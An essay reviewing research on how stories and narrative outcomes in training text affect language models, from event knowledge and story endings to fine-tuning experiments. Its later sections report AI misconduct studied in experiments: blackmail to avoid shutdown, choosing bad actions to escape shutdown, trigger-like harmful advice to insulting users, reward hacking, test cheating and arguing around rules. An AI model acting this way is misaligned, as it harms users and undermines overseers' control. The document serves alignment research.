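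Whether a thief gets caught is also harder for a model to judge than whether an event is possible, because arrest and escape are both possible. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested which sentence in each of 1,215 pairs five models rated as more probable. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is likelier. These models were much smaller than current ones, so the weakness may have shrunk.

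News overrepresents violent deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from fifteen causes in 2023 with articles that mentioned them. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage.

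Newspapers also pass over many violent deaths. Casolino's *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) searched 42 million records from the *New York Times* and three Italian papers. When only a few people died abroad, the papers wrote fewer articles the further away the deaths were. The Italian papers reported the death of one woman about a third as often as the death of one man. Under wartime and Fascist censorship, they left out about three-quarters of domestic deaths and suicides.

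The news's preference for murder stories probably makes justice look more reliable than it is, because police usually solve murders. Suppose a newspaper gave equal space to murders and property crimes and reported each outcome correctly. Its readers would see police clear 42% of cases. But there were about 370 property crimes for every murder in 2025, and police cleared between 17% and 18% of the two combined. Solved cases also lead to further articles about the arrest, the trial and the sentence, while an unsolved burglary seldom gets even one. News may therefore show too little impunity, the opposite of what people fear from fiction.

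### Narrative in a real training corpus

Nobody has measured how often wrongs go unpunished in a large training corpus. In the closest study, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) examines how much narrative structure such a corpus contains and where it appears. The Dolma corpus it uses is open, almost entirely English, and has more than three trillion tokens from web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and social media.

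The researchers annotated about 400 three-sentence passages by hand. They checked three language models against these annotations and used one, Gemma, to label larger sets of about 25,000 passages. They then trained smaller, cheaper classifiers on those labels and used them to score about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents on twelve features. Some features concern the characters, such as how far we see events through one person's eyes and how central conflict is. Others concern the setting, such as time, place and sensory detail, or the events, such as whether one causes the next.

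Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, scored high on conflict and on a character's point of view. Wikipedia scored low on both but high on placing events in time. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections were rich in personal viewpoint. Text about crime and law was high in conflict but low in viewpoint, which suggests that much of the wrongdoing in the corpus is reported from an outsider's perspective.

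Source and format labels are too coarse to identify kinds of story. Passages from Reddit differed from one another slightly more than passages from the corpus as a whole did. A developer who added more Reddit text to get more stories would also get many other kinds of text.

Punishment is not among the twelve features. A high score for conflict could come from a murder or a divorce, and the scores don't record how the conflict ended. Adding a label for punishment wouldn't be enough, because the researchers had on average three or four passages from each document, and a three-sentence passage seldom contains both a crime and its consequences. Someone would have to read whole documents to the end. The sample deliberately overrepresents narrative, so its scores don't show how common stories are in Dolma. The study also didn't test whether any of this affects what a trained model does.

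### Three routes from statistic to conduct

Even a complete count wouldn't show how a pattern in the text could change what an assistant does. This could happen in at least three ways, each of which depends on a premise that the count can't establish.

A model might learn from stories that wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer, and act on that. It would have to apply an expectation from fiction to its own situation, even though training on prediction rewards keeping genres apart. It would also have to choose its actions by their results, to pursue a goal that wrongdoing would serve. If both conditions hold, stories with more punishment should help, but only as a deterrent. A model that behaves well because it expects to get caught has no reason to do so when it can tell that nobody is checking.

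An assistant might instead take on the habits of a character. Post-training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant would, and the model may build that role partly out of characters it has read about. It could pick up bad habits this way if it connects the assistant with characters who do wrong, such as the scheming computers of science fiction. Whether the character is punished at the end matters much less here. If the poisoner in a detective novel kills people throughout the book and is hanged on the last page, a model that picked up his habits would pick them up from the whole book.

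Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, defend a broad version of this idea. They argue that models absorb roles such as hero, villain and underdog from human writing, and that these roles surface in long conversations. Their paper reviews other people's research without testing the hypothesis, and some of that research could support the opposite worry. In one study they discuss, models played characters less convincingly the more villainous the characters were, which the researchers attributed to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest that kind characters dominate the training text. If so, a model that borrows from characters should mostly borrow good habits. They also acknowledge that post-training changes models so much that it is hard to trace a habit back to stories.

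The remaining possibility is that a model continues a story already under way. For example, an assistant that manages a company's accounts might read a month of emails in which managers hide losses from the auditors, and then a request to change one more figure. Read as a document, this is the middle of a fraud story, and the most likely next event may be another false figure. The model could continue the story without having a villainous personality or any belief about whether fraud pays. But the situation would have to read enough like a story, and post-training would have to leave enough of the habit of continuing text to outweigh the assistant's usual conduct.

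In this case, earlier unpunished wrongdoing would matter as a clue to the kind of story, as in the gangster example. There is some evidence that context can lead a trained assistant away from its trained behaviour. Rigby and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers filled a prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour, and the models became more likely to comply as the number of examples increased. But those examples showed the behaviour the researchers wanted to elicit, which is a stronger influence than a story's plot.

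### Predicting a reward and receiving one

A text predictor that reads about a rewarded theft has not received a reward for stealing. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much this difference can matter. An agent can either break a rule to finish a task or keep the rule and leave the task undone. Suppose people reward finishing the task 80% of the time and keeping the rule the other 20%. A system trained to predict which act people will reward should give those same probabilities. A system trained on its own rewards should finish the task every time, because that earns a reward 80% of the time, while finishing it in only 80% of cases and keeping the rule in the rest earns a reward 68% of the time.

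Likewise, a predictor that reads the invented stories should learn that 71% of wrongs bring no penalty in the scene. But a system that committed the wrongs itself, and on average gained more from them than from behaving well, would learn to always commit them. The agents that played text games for points were in the same position as this second system.

Brennan and colleagues propose testing this on an openly available language model, using tasks in which a goal conflicts with a rule and varying the stakes on each side. In one condition the model would learn to predict which action people had rewarded, and in the other it would learn from the rewards for its own actions. Some versions would keep retraining on their whole history and others only on current examples. The researchers would also train the model in a "sandbox", an environment that rewards finishing the task even if that breaks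 the rule, to find out how quickly its good conduct declines.

So far they have run the comparison only on small neural networks, whose sole inputs were the two stakes. These are the results for networks that kept retraining on their whole history:

| Measure | Trained to predict rewards | Trained on own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from people's actual reward frequencies (0 is a perfect match) | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
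| Chance of breaking a rule when the task's stakes were twice the highest in training | 9% | 69% |
| Chance of breaking a rule after about 21 sandbox rounds per situation | 12% | 0% |

The last two rows cover situations in which people had never rewarded breaking the rule. The network trained on its own rewards went to extremes. It obeyed perfectly in familiar situations of this kind, and the sandbox couldn't change that, but it mostly broke the rule when the stakes were unusually high. Without their history, both kinds of network soon changed their behavior in the sandbox.

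This result is hard to apply to stories because the researchers used the first network's predicted chance of reward as its chance of acting, so its prediction was also its behaviour. A language model can predict that people will applaud a bribe and still refuse to pay one. If the proposed experiment found that a language model trained only to predict rewarded acts began to perform them, that would be evidence that learning to expect a reward for an act can lead to performing it. A fairer test of stories would add a condition in which the model reads about other people's rewards, as Bandura's children watched someone else get the sweets.

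### Where the comparison with children fails

The children in the experiment could learn an attack without imitating it until someone offered them stickers. Pretraining has no such gap between learning and performing, because the model is trained and tested on the same task, predicting text. A gap appears only after post-training, when an assistant may be able to describe a fraud in detail but refuse to commit it. Asking a pretrained model to continue a crime story is therefore more like offering the children stickers to imitate the attack than like watching them play freely.

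A spanking on film restrains a child who might like to hit the doll and wouldn't like to be spanked. The child has also seen or been part of real spankings, quarrels and apologies. Kauf and colleagues note that people learn how events go by taking part in them and watching them, as well as by hearing about them. A model in pretraining has only the descriptions, so it can't learn from experience that a boy who is hit may hit back, as a child does within a day.

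But a text predictor gets far more descriptions of wrongdoing than any child does, and from more points of view. A child may see one cartoon in which the bully wins, while the training text may include the bully's story along with the victim's diary, the court report, a reviewer's complaint that the ending was immoral, and Bandura's paper about the Bobo doll.

Several effects that psychologists look for in audiences have no clear counterpart in a language model. An exciting film can raise a viewer's pulse, but a model has no body, so arousal can't explain anything it does. Priming has a closer parallel, because a violent passage in the prompt makes violent words more probable, but that influence ends when the passage leaves the prompt. A four-year-old may fail to connect an arrest with a punch half an hour earlier, whereas a model given text that contains both can use one to predict the other.

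## How language models end stories

If a language model reproduced how often punishment, reward or nothing follows a wrong in its training text, wrongdoers in its stories would escape punishment about as often as those in human stories. The studies that compare machine and human stories don't report how often wrongdoers escape in either, but they do show that the two end differently.

### Happier and tidier endings

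In an early comparison, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 plot summaries of recent films from Wikipedia. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, along with disguised versions of its title and opening situation, and asked it to write its own summary. Trained annotators then sorted 440 of the summaries by story arc, the pattern of rises and falls in the main character's fortunes.

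Two arcs that end badly were much more common in the human summaries than in GPT-4's. The main character's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fell, recovered and fell again in 9.3% of the human stories and 1.7% of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, the main character got into trouble and then out of it. This was also the most common arc among human writers, but it made up a smaller share of their stories.

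A story arc doesn't show what happens to wrongdoers, because it follows the main character, who may be the criminal or the detective. If a gangster film ends with the gangster dead, the arc falls because the criminal is punished. If a detective film ends happily, the murderer has probably been caught. GPT-4's happy endings could therefore mean either that more villains are punished or that fewer criminal main characters are.

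Newer models also write tidy stories. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, including its own. The main character's choices resolved the plot in 69% of the machine stories and 46% of the human ones. The narrator commented openly on the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. Human writers more often presented the main character's choices as morally mixed (59% of stories, against 38% for the models).

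The difference most relevant to punishment is how the trouble ends. In 47% of the machine stories, but only 27% of the human ones, the characters resolved it by coming to understand or accept something, instead of by acting on the world, for example through an arrest. A machine version of the car theft might end with the thief returning the car, ashamed, and the owner forgiving him. The coders of the National Television Violence Study would have recorded a punishment because they counted regret as punishment, while a criminologist would have recorded an unreported theft.

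Machine stories also leave less open about their main characters. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 200 stories from a Reddit forum with 4,400 that eight models wrote from matching prompts. They classified the main characters on eight contrasts, such as simple or complex. On seven of these, the majority of characters fell on the same side in human and machine stories. The exception was closure, as most characters in the machine stories reached a definite conclusion and most in the human stories did not.

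The classifier, a language model, found closure for 25% of the characters in a set of test stories, while people who labelled the same stories found it for 41%. That error alone would produce a gap between human and machine stories only if the classifier missed closure more often in the human ones. A character can also have closure without justice, as when a thief retires to a beach with the money.

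Characters in machine-written stories also have friendlier relationships than those in human stories. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, linked each pair of characters who appeared in the same passage of a science-fiction story. A link scored +1 if the pair's shared passages were mostly positive in tone and −1 if they were mostly negative. The average was −0.061 for 168 human stories and between 0.235 and 0.659 for four models, so about 47% of the links were positive in the human stories and 62% to 83% in the machine ones. The method measures the mood of a passage, so two friends running from a monster may be scored −1. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, so some of the gap may reflect changes in science fiction since they were written.

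Some stories by language models may contain hardly any wrongdoing to punish. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. In most of them, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. If a model writes about few crimes, a low number of unpunished criminals is little evidence that it tends to punish them.

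### One opening continued by four versions of a model

These comparisons all use finished assistants, so they can't show whether the tidiness comes from the training text or from later training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, separated the two with OLMo, an open model whose developers have released versions from several stages of its training. The base version has only been through pretraining. The developers then trained it first to imitate example answers, then to favour the kind of answer people prefer, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve tasks with checkable answers.

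Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two less selective sources. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length and had all four versions continue it, five times each. They compared the results with the human author's continuation. Every version had the same architecture, size and pretraining, so differences between them should come mostly from the later stages of training.

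A classifier then labelled the main emotion of every sentence. These are the approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Who continued the story | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all later stages | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the finished model wrote less than half as much as they did. Later training therefore removed about five-sixths of the base model's conflict. The pattern held at all four cut points, including the one that left only the last tenth of the story to write.

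Li and colleagues conclude that the finished model ended up further from human writing than the base model, but their figures don't support this when compared in percentage points. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human share, and the finished model's was 12.5 points below it. On neutral sentences, both models were 16 points from the human share, in opposite directions. It would be more accurate to say that later training took the model from more drama than human writing has to less.

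Two other measures show the change stage by stage. The first is how unevenly a story moves between topics. A high figure means the story lingers on some subjects and then jumps to another. The second is how much writing style varies from story to story, with human variation set at 1.

| Version | Unevenness of topic | Variation in style |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
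| After imitating example answers | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After training on preferences | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 0.081 | 0.52 |

On both measures, nearly all of the change had happened by the end of preference training, before the last stage. The large drop in style between the base model and the next version may partly reflect a difference in prompts, because the researchers gave the base model only the opening but gave later versions an instruction to continue it.

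The same team compared base and finished versions of three other models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In all three, later training reduced the combined share of sentences with conflict or surprise, from 55–68% to 33–39%. That is slightly below the 41% for human authors, whereas OLMo dropped to about 20%.

The base model's result fits poorly with the idea that a predictor copies the statistics of its text. A model that used its context well should have continued a *New Yorker* story with about as much conflict as *New Yorker* authors include. Li and colleagues suspect that emotional genres are overrepresented on the web and pulled the base model towards melodrama. Alternatively, small errors may have built up, because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so one unneeded quarrel makes another more likely. Either way, even a model straight out of pretraining may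 write stories whose wrongdoers fare differently from those in the stories it learned from.

After the later stages of training, a story's opening had less effect on how the model continued it. The human writers from the three sources differed by 17.8 percentage points in how much conflict and surprise they included, but the finished model's continuations differed by only 3.3 points. If endings follow the same pattern as emotion, a count of how different genres treat wrongdoing would probably predict the finished model's endings less accurately than the base model's.

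### Why later training changes stories so much

Tian and colleagues had suggested that training on human ratings might be why GPT-4's stories are so positive, but they couldn't test this. The OLMo results support a version of this explanation, but they don't show which examples or ratings were responsible.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara. These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use in later training. Even there, lighthouse stories are rare, and many of the other stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content. A small part of this later data seems to have had a very large influence, so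 counting the endings in that data might not predict how the assistant ends stories either.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* how training can amplify a slight preference until it affects nearly all of a model's stories. They trained a model to write stories that would score highly with a second model, itself trained on people's choices between pairs of stories. The scores kept rising, but quality on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

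The same process could affect endings. If disposition theory is right, readers somewhat prefer stories in which the villain suffers, and training on their choices could make nearly every villain suffer. If raters prefer forgiveness instead, nearly every villain could end up repenting. Either kind of ending would look tidy, and the published comparisons can't distinguish between them.

Training models for good conduct may also make their villains half-hearted, and a half-hearted villain is easier to redeem at the end of a story. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The average score for faithfulness to the character fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and the models with the most safety training had particular trouble with villains.

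### Choosing to punish and expecting punishment

When models choose a punishment themselves, they can be harsher than people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or with up to 20 points for himself. An observer who has 10 points sees the division and can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The observer gains nothing by this, and the cheated player gets no compensation.

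The researchers had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults play the observer for 60 rounds. They ran four models 1,017 times each, giving each run the age, sex and personality scores of one participant. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. The models followed something close to an all-or-nothing rule, with a punishment rate that jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split and then stayed high. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

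The models had no real money at stake, which may partly explain their insensitivity to cost, although the people risked only a tenth of a yuan per round. The game is also a variant of a well-known experiment, so a model whose training data described it may produce the answer the researchers seem to be looking for. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been following a learned rule, "punish unfairness".

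None of this shows that the models expect unfair people to be punished. The observer in the game decides whether to punish and doesn't have to predict anything. A model could choose to punish a 16–14 split and still predict, correctly, that most people would let such a small unfairness pass. To measure expectation, the researchers could have asked each model what share of human observers would pay to punish that split, then compared the answer with what the 1,017 people did.

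The same distinction can reconcile how a model plays the game with how it ends stories. A model that immediately punishes a stingy player may still write a story in which a thief is forgiven, because it is asked to judge the player but to give the story a satisfying ending. It treats the act as wrong in both cases.

### The count that would settle it

Assistants' stories are tidier than the human stories researchers have compared them with, and the OLMo experiment suggests that much of this tidiness develops after pretraining. These findings do not show whether assistants punish more wrongdoers in their stories. To find out, researchers would need to combine the OLMo design with the questions that television coders asked.

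Researchers could start with human stories that contain a clear wrong in the first half, leaving out acts of rescue or self-defence. They would cut each story off after the wrong and have the base model and each later version finish it. Coders who didn't know which ending was human would then record what happened to the wrongdoer, both in the same scene and by the end of the story. They should record arrest, revenge, private loss, remorse and forgiveness separate from one another, because a single category of "punishment" would hide the difference between a thief who goes to prison and one who only feels remorse. They should also record whether the wrongdoer gained any lasting benefit from the wrong.

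The sample could be fairly small. If 60% of wrongdoers suffered some penalty in the human endings and 70% in the assistant's, about 350 stories from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing genres would require more stories, but it would show whether the assistant's endings punish wrongdoers as often in gangster stories as in detective stories.

A study that starts every story with a wrong could not measure how often a model writes about wrongdoing without being asked to. To measure that, coders would need stories written from neutral prompts. Russell and colleagues have released their 51,336 machine-written stories, so part of this work could begin without generating new ones.

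## Experiments that train or prompt language models with stories

In 2026, several teams trained language models on stories, or put stories in the models' prompts, and then tested the models on tasks other than storytelling. Separate tasks were needed because a model can write stories in which every thief repents and still give a user dangerous advice. The teams found that stories can change what an assistant does, but none set out to test whether the wrongdoer's fate matters.

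### Helpers who turn on rude people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) used a language model to write thousands of short stories in which one person asks another for help with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. In some stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly wrong or harmful advice. In the others, everyone is polite and the advice is good.

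The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 or 2,000 of the harmful kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, which means they trained the finished model further on a small collection of text. Each example was a request for a story followed by the story, so no example showed the model giving a user harmful advice.

Another model then played the user in conversations on twelve topics, including insulin doses and a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The stories had contained no medical, financial, legal or coding advice. In half the conversations, the user insulted the assistant once. Models trained on 100 harmful stories never gave harmful advice to polite users, but they gave it in 16% of the conversations with rude users, compared with 0.9% for models trained only on benign stories.

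Some of that 16% may come from the assistant giving in to an angry user who seemed to reject its safe advice. The researchers ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, a user mentions a serious reaction to a painkiller related to ibuprofen, insults the assistant's writing, then asks whether to take ibuprofen or acetaminophen. In this test, the models trained on 100 harmful stories recommended the dangerous option almost as rarely as GPT-4.1 without this training. Those trained on 2,000 recommended it in 8.4% to 64.4% of replies, depending on the scenario. The evidence is therefore strong when a third of the stories show the harm and weaker when fewer than 2% do.

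The instructions for writing the stories specified the insult and the bad advice, but not what should happen to the helper afterwards. They also required neutral narration that didn't comment on anyone's actions. Because each story covers a single conversation and the harm is subtle, most of the helpers probably went unpunished, but the researchers don't report how many. In one complete story from a related experiment, a man advises a woman who wants a second dog to keep it in a kitchen cabinet and to understate its weight on the paperwork. She loses patience and leaves, which is a mild penalty at most.

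An assistant can pick up harmful behaviour from stories in which the harm apparently goes unpunished, but it might have picked up the same behaviour if every helper in the stories had been fired. The result fits better with the idea that an assistant takes on characters' habits than with the idea that it learns wrongdoing pays, since the helpers gain nothing from their bad advice except perhaps revenge.

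The same researchers showed that an assistant can also acquire a preference that no character states. They took conversations about spreadsheets and about comforting people in distress, and had a model add narration in which the helper's body language suggested liking one kind of work and disliking the other. The helpers gave good advice on both. After fine-tuning on these conversations, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over a comforting task 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the narration had been neutral. Because such small narrative details can change a model's preferences, a few lines about a character's arrest might also have an effect.

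In further experiments, the assistant copied helpful, polite characters more than dismissive or sarcastic ones, so a kind adviser who does wrong may be a worse influence than an obvious villain. But the researchers trained all these models on thousands of nearly identical stories and little else. When they mixed the stories into ordinary text, as in pretraining, the characters influenced the assistant much less.

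### Text about good and bad AI systems

The characters in those stories were human, and AI characters had no significantly greater influence in early trials. Other teams have focused on text about AI because they worry that science fiction and discussions of AI risk lead models to predict that AI systems will misbehave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data and added millions of generated documents, about 1% of the total, to the data for others. In these documents, which included research papers, news articles and science fiction, an AI system facing a difficult choice behaves either well or badly.

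They then gave the models two-choice questions about what an AI should do when misbehaving would be useful to it, for example by helping it avoid a shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in the first column but not the second. The last column covers the same questions as the first, asked after post-training and with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

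| Change to the training text | Situations in the documents | New situations | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to new situations and survived post-training. The effect of documents about badly behaved AI depended on when they were added. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to remove. But adding the documents near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in bad choices,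 although that model was trained on only about a tenth as many.

These questions test what a model predicts more than how it behaves. Before post-training, a model that picks the bad option is mostly predicting what an AI in that position would do. It hasn't copied itself to another computer or deceived anybody, and models this small could hardly carry out such a plan.

The instructions called for the AI's action, its reasons, and why it rejected the alternative. As with the stories about rude people, they left out what happened afterwards. In one document, a code-checking AI reports a security flaw even though this will lead to an audit of its own work. The document justifies the report by the harm that a break-in would do. A model could evidently learn to prefer the good option without reading about any AI that suffered for choosing the bad one.

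Tice and colleagues also tried classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both had much less effect than the documents about specific difficult choices. Those documents resembled the test questions far more closely, so the result doesn't show that fiction has little influence. Most of the text in the novels was also plot and scenery, and few of their characters faced anything like a shutdown. The stories about the virtuous being helped when the prompt told the model that it was that being.

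Training on fiction worked better at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In fictional tests, Claude had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training a model on generated stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. A larger collection that combined such stories with other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Those figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the stories.

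Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure arose because Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. As evidence, they report that Claude misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a different name. Stories in a prompt can also affect a model without any training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Bad company corrupts good morals* that negative stories lowered models' scores on a moral test by 12% to 31% on average.

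Anthropic's team also found that examples of good behavior worked better when they included reasons. Training Claude on thousands of transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A story that shows a wrongdoer going to prison without explaining why the act was wrong might resemble the less effective transcripts.

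### What later training can undo

The improvement at Anthropic lasted through reinforcement learning, but that later training also encouraged good conduct. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when a small part of the later training encourages bad conduct.

One experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One model trained on 190 million tokens of documents, many with worked examples, about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents had determined what each model learned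 from examples that fitted either motive.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter for profit. The model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. The children in Bandura's experiment likewise remembered the attack whether or not they imitated it.

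Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised, by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. Their largest model followed those two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank when they also replaced the documents' worked examples of these rules with general descriptions. In this experiment, reading about a rule did affect the model's behaviour, but much less reliably than practising it.

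All this concerns invented rules about shipping, which nothing else in a model's training text supports. A vast amount of other text supports a rule against theft, so a few contrary examples might weaken it less, and even a few thousand stories about successful thieves might have little effect.

### From reactions to the belief behind them

If stories affect a model through their endings, the model must generalise from particular outcomes to a rule that the stories may never state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* that models can make a similar generalisation.

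The researchers started from Aaron Beck's theory of depression, on which cognitive behavioural therapy is based. According to Beck, a person's immediate reactions to events come from a few core beliefs about himself. Someone who thinks he is incapable may blame himself for missing a bus and not bother to look for another. The researchers chose three negative beliefs, that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. For each belief, they wrote a few hundred reactions that someone who held it might have to everyday events. The events were the same in all six sets, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

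They trained ten models on each set separately, then gave them a questionnaire about 96 situations. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions asked for immediate reactions, as in training. Others asked about things the models had not trained on, such as how they would cope with a problem, what they would remember, or how they would explain an event. On the second kind, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 17%.

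"Belief" here means a consistent pattern in the replies a model prefers, with or without any inner conviction. The pattern also affected how the models handled an unrelated task. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief.

The training text resembles stories about wrongdoing because it repeatedly shows an event and what follows it. The easiest way for the model to predict what follows is to learn the rule that connects the two. Suppose that in one set of stories a clerk takes money from the till and his colleagues call the police, while in another set they shrug. A model trained on the second set might learn a rule such as "nobody here minds" and apply it to expense claims or exam cheating. This is closer to learning from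 consequences than to copying a helper's bad advice, because the rule appears only in the response to the event.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect from stories. A reaction expresses someone's view of an event, whereas an arrest is another event that the model has to interpret. The models also gave the reactions as their own replies, while a story reports what happened to somebody else. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, the shift in one model fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points, so three-quarters of the effect remained. It fell to 11.2 points when they presented the sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in reactions from a second belief also weakened the effect, and ordinary fiction mixes stories in which wrongdoers escape with stories in which they don't.

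### Reading about a reward and getting one

Training can also reward the model itself for wrongdoing. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first used documents, example answers and rewards to train an open model from OpenAI to follow a short constitution, whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming a test. They then rewarded the model for breaking these rules, in one experiment for answering certain harmful requests and in another for cheating on programming tasks.

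The earlier training slowed the first kind of misbehaviour. Halfway through the later training, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The models also learned to cheat on the programming tasks, although they cheated less than the original model on a different set of written tasks. They had evidently learned the rules well enough to argue around them, since 92% of their harmful answers included written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

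Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding. But Anthropic's team measured conduct in models that had not been rewarded for misbehaviour during training. Reasons may help a model decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but not protect it when training repeatedly rewards it for breaking the rules.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar limit. Documents convinced a model that gaming its reward was compatible with good behaviour, but the model still became misaligned more widely once it had learned to game the reward in training.

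These results suggest that real rewards can outweigh what a model has read. They don't measure how strongly a narrated reward affects a model, because Khursheed and colleagues had no group that read about other people profiting from breaking rules.

### An experiment with three endings

None of these studies holds the wrongdoing constant and varies only whether it is punished, and no other study is known to do so. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They inserted short first-person moral comments into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents, half of that text harmful and half harmless. They trained other models on the same documents without the comments.

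Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas that weren't in their training data. At the larger of two model sizes, they scored 19 percentage points higher than models trained on the comments only near the end. Removing the harmful documents produced no such improvement. Training a model on accounts of a wrong together with a response to it may therefore be more useful than leaving the wrong out of its training data.

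The television coders counted criticism from another character as punishment, but these comments come from a critic outside the text and the wrongdoer never hears them, so they don't punish him. Minder and colleagues also placed each comment at a random point and based it only on the text before that point, so a comment could condemn a fraud even if the text hadn't yet shown whether the fraudster got caught. The benefit also depended on post-training that used the same voice as the comments.

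A direct test could borrow the two-step method of *Story Imprinting*, which holds the dialogue fixed and changes the narration. Researchers would write perhaps 2,000 stories in which a trusted adviser does something clearly wrong for his own gain. For example, an accountant hides a client's loss to protect his bonus. Each story would have three endings of equal length, with the text before them unchanged. In one, the firm finds out and dismisses him. In another, he collects the bonus and buys a house. In the third, he goes home and nothing more happens.

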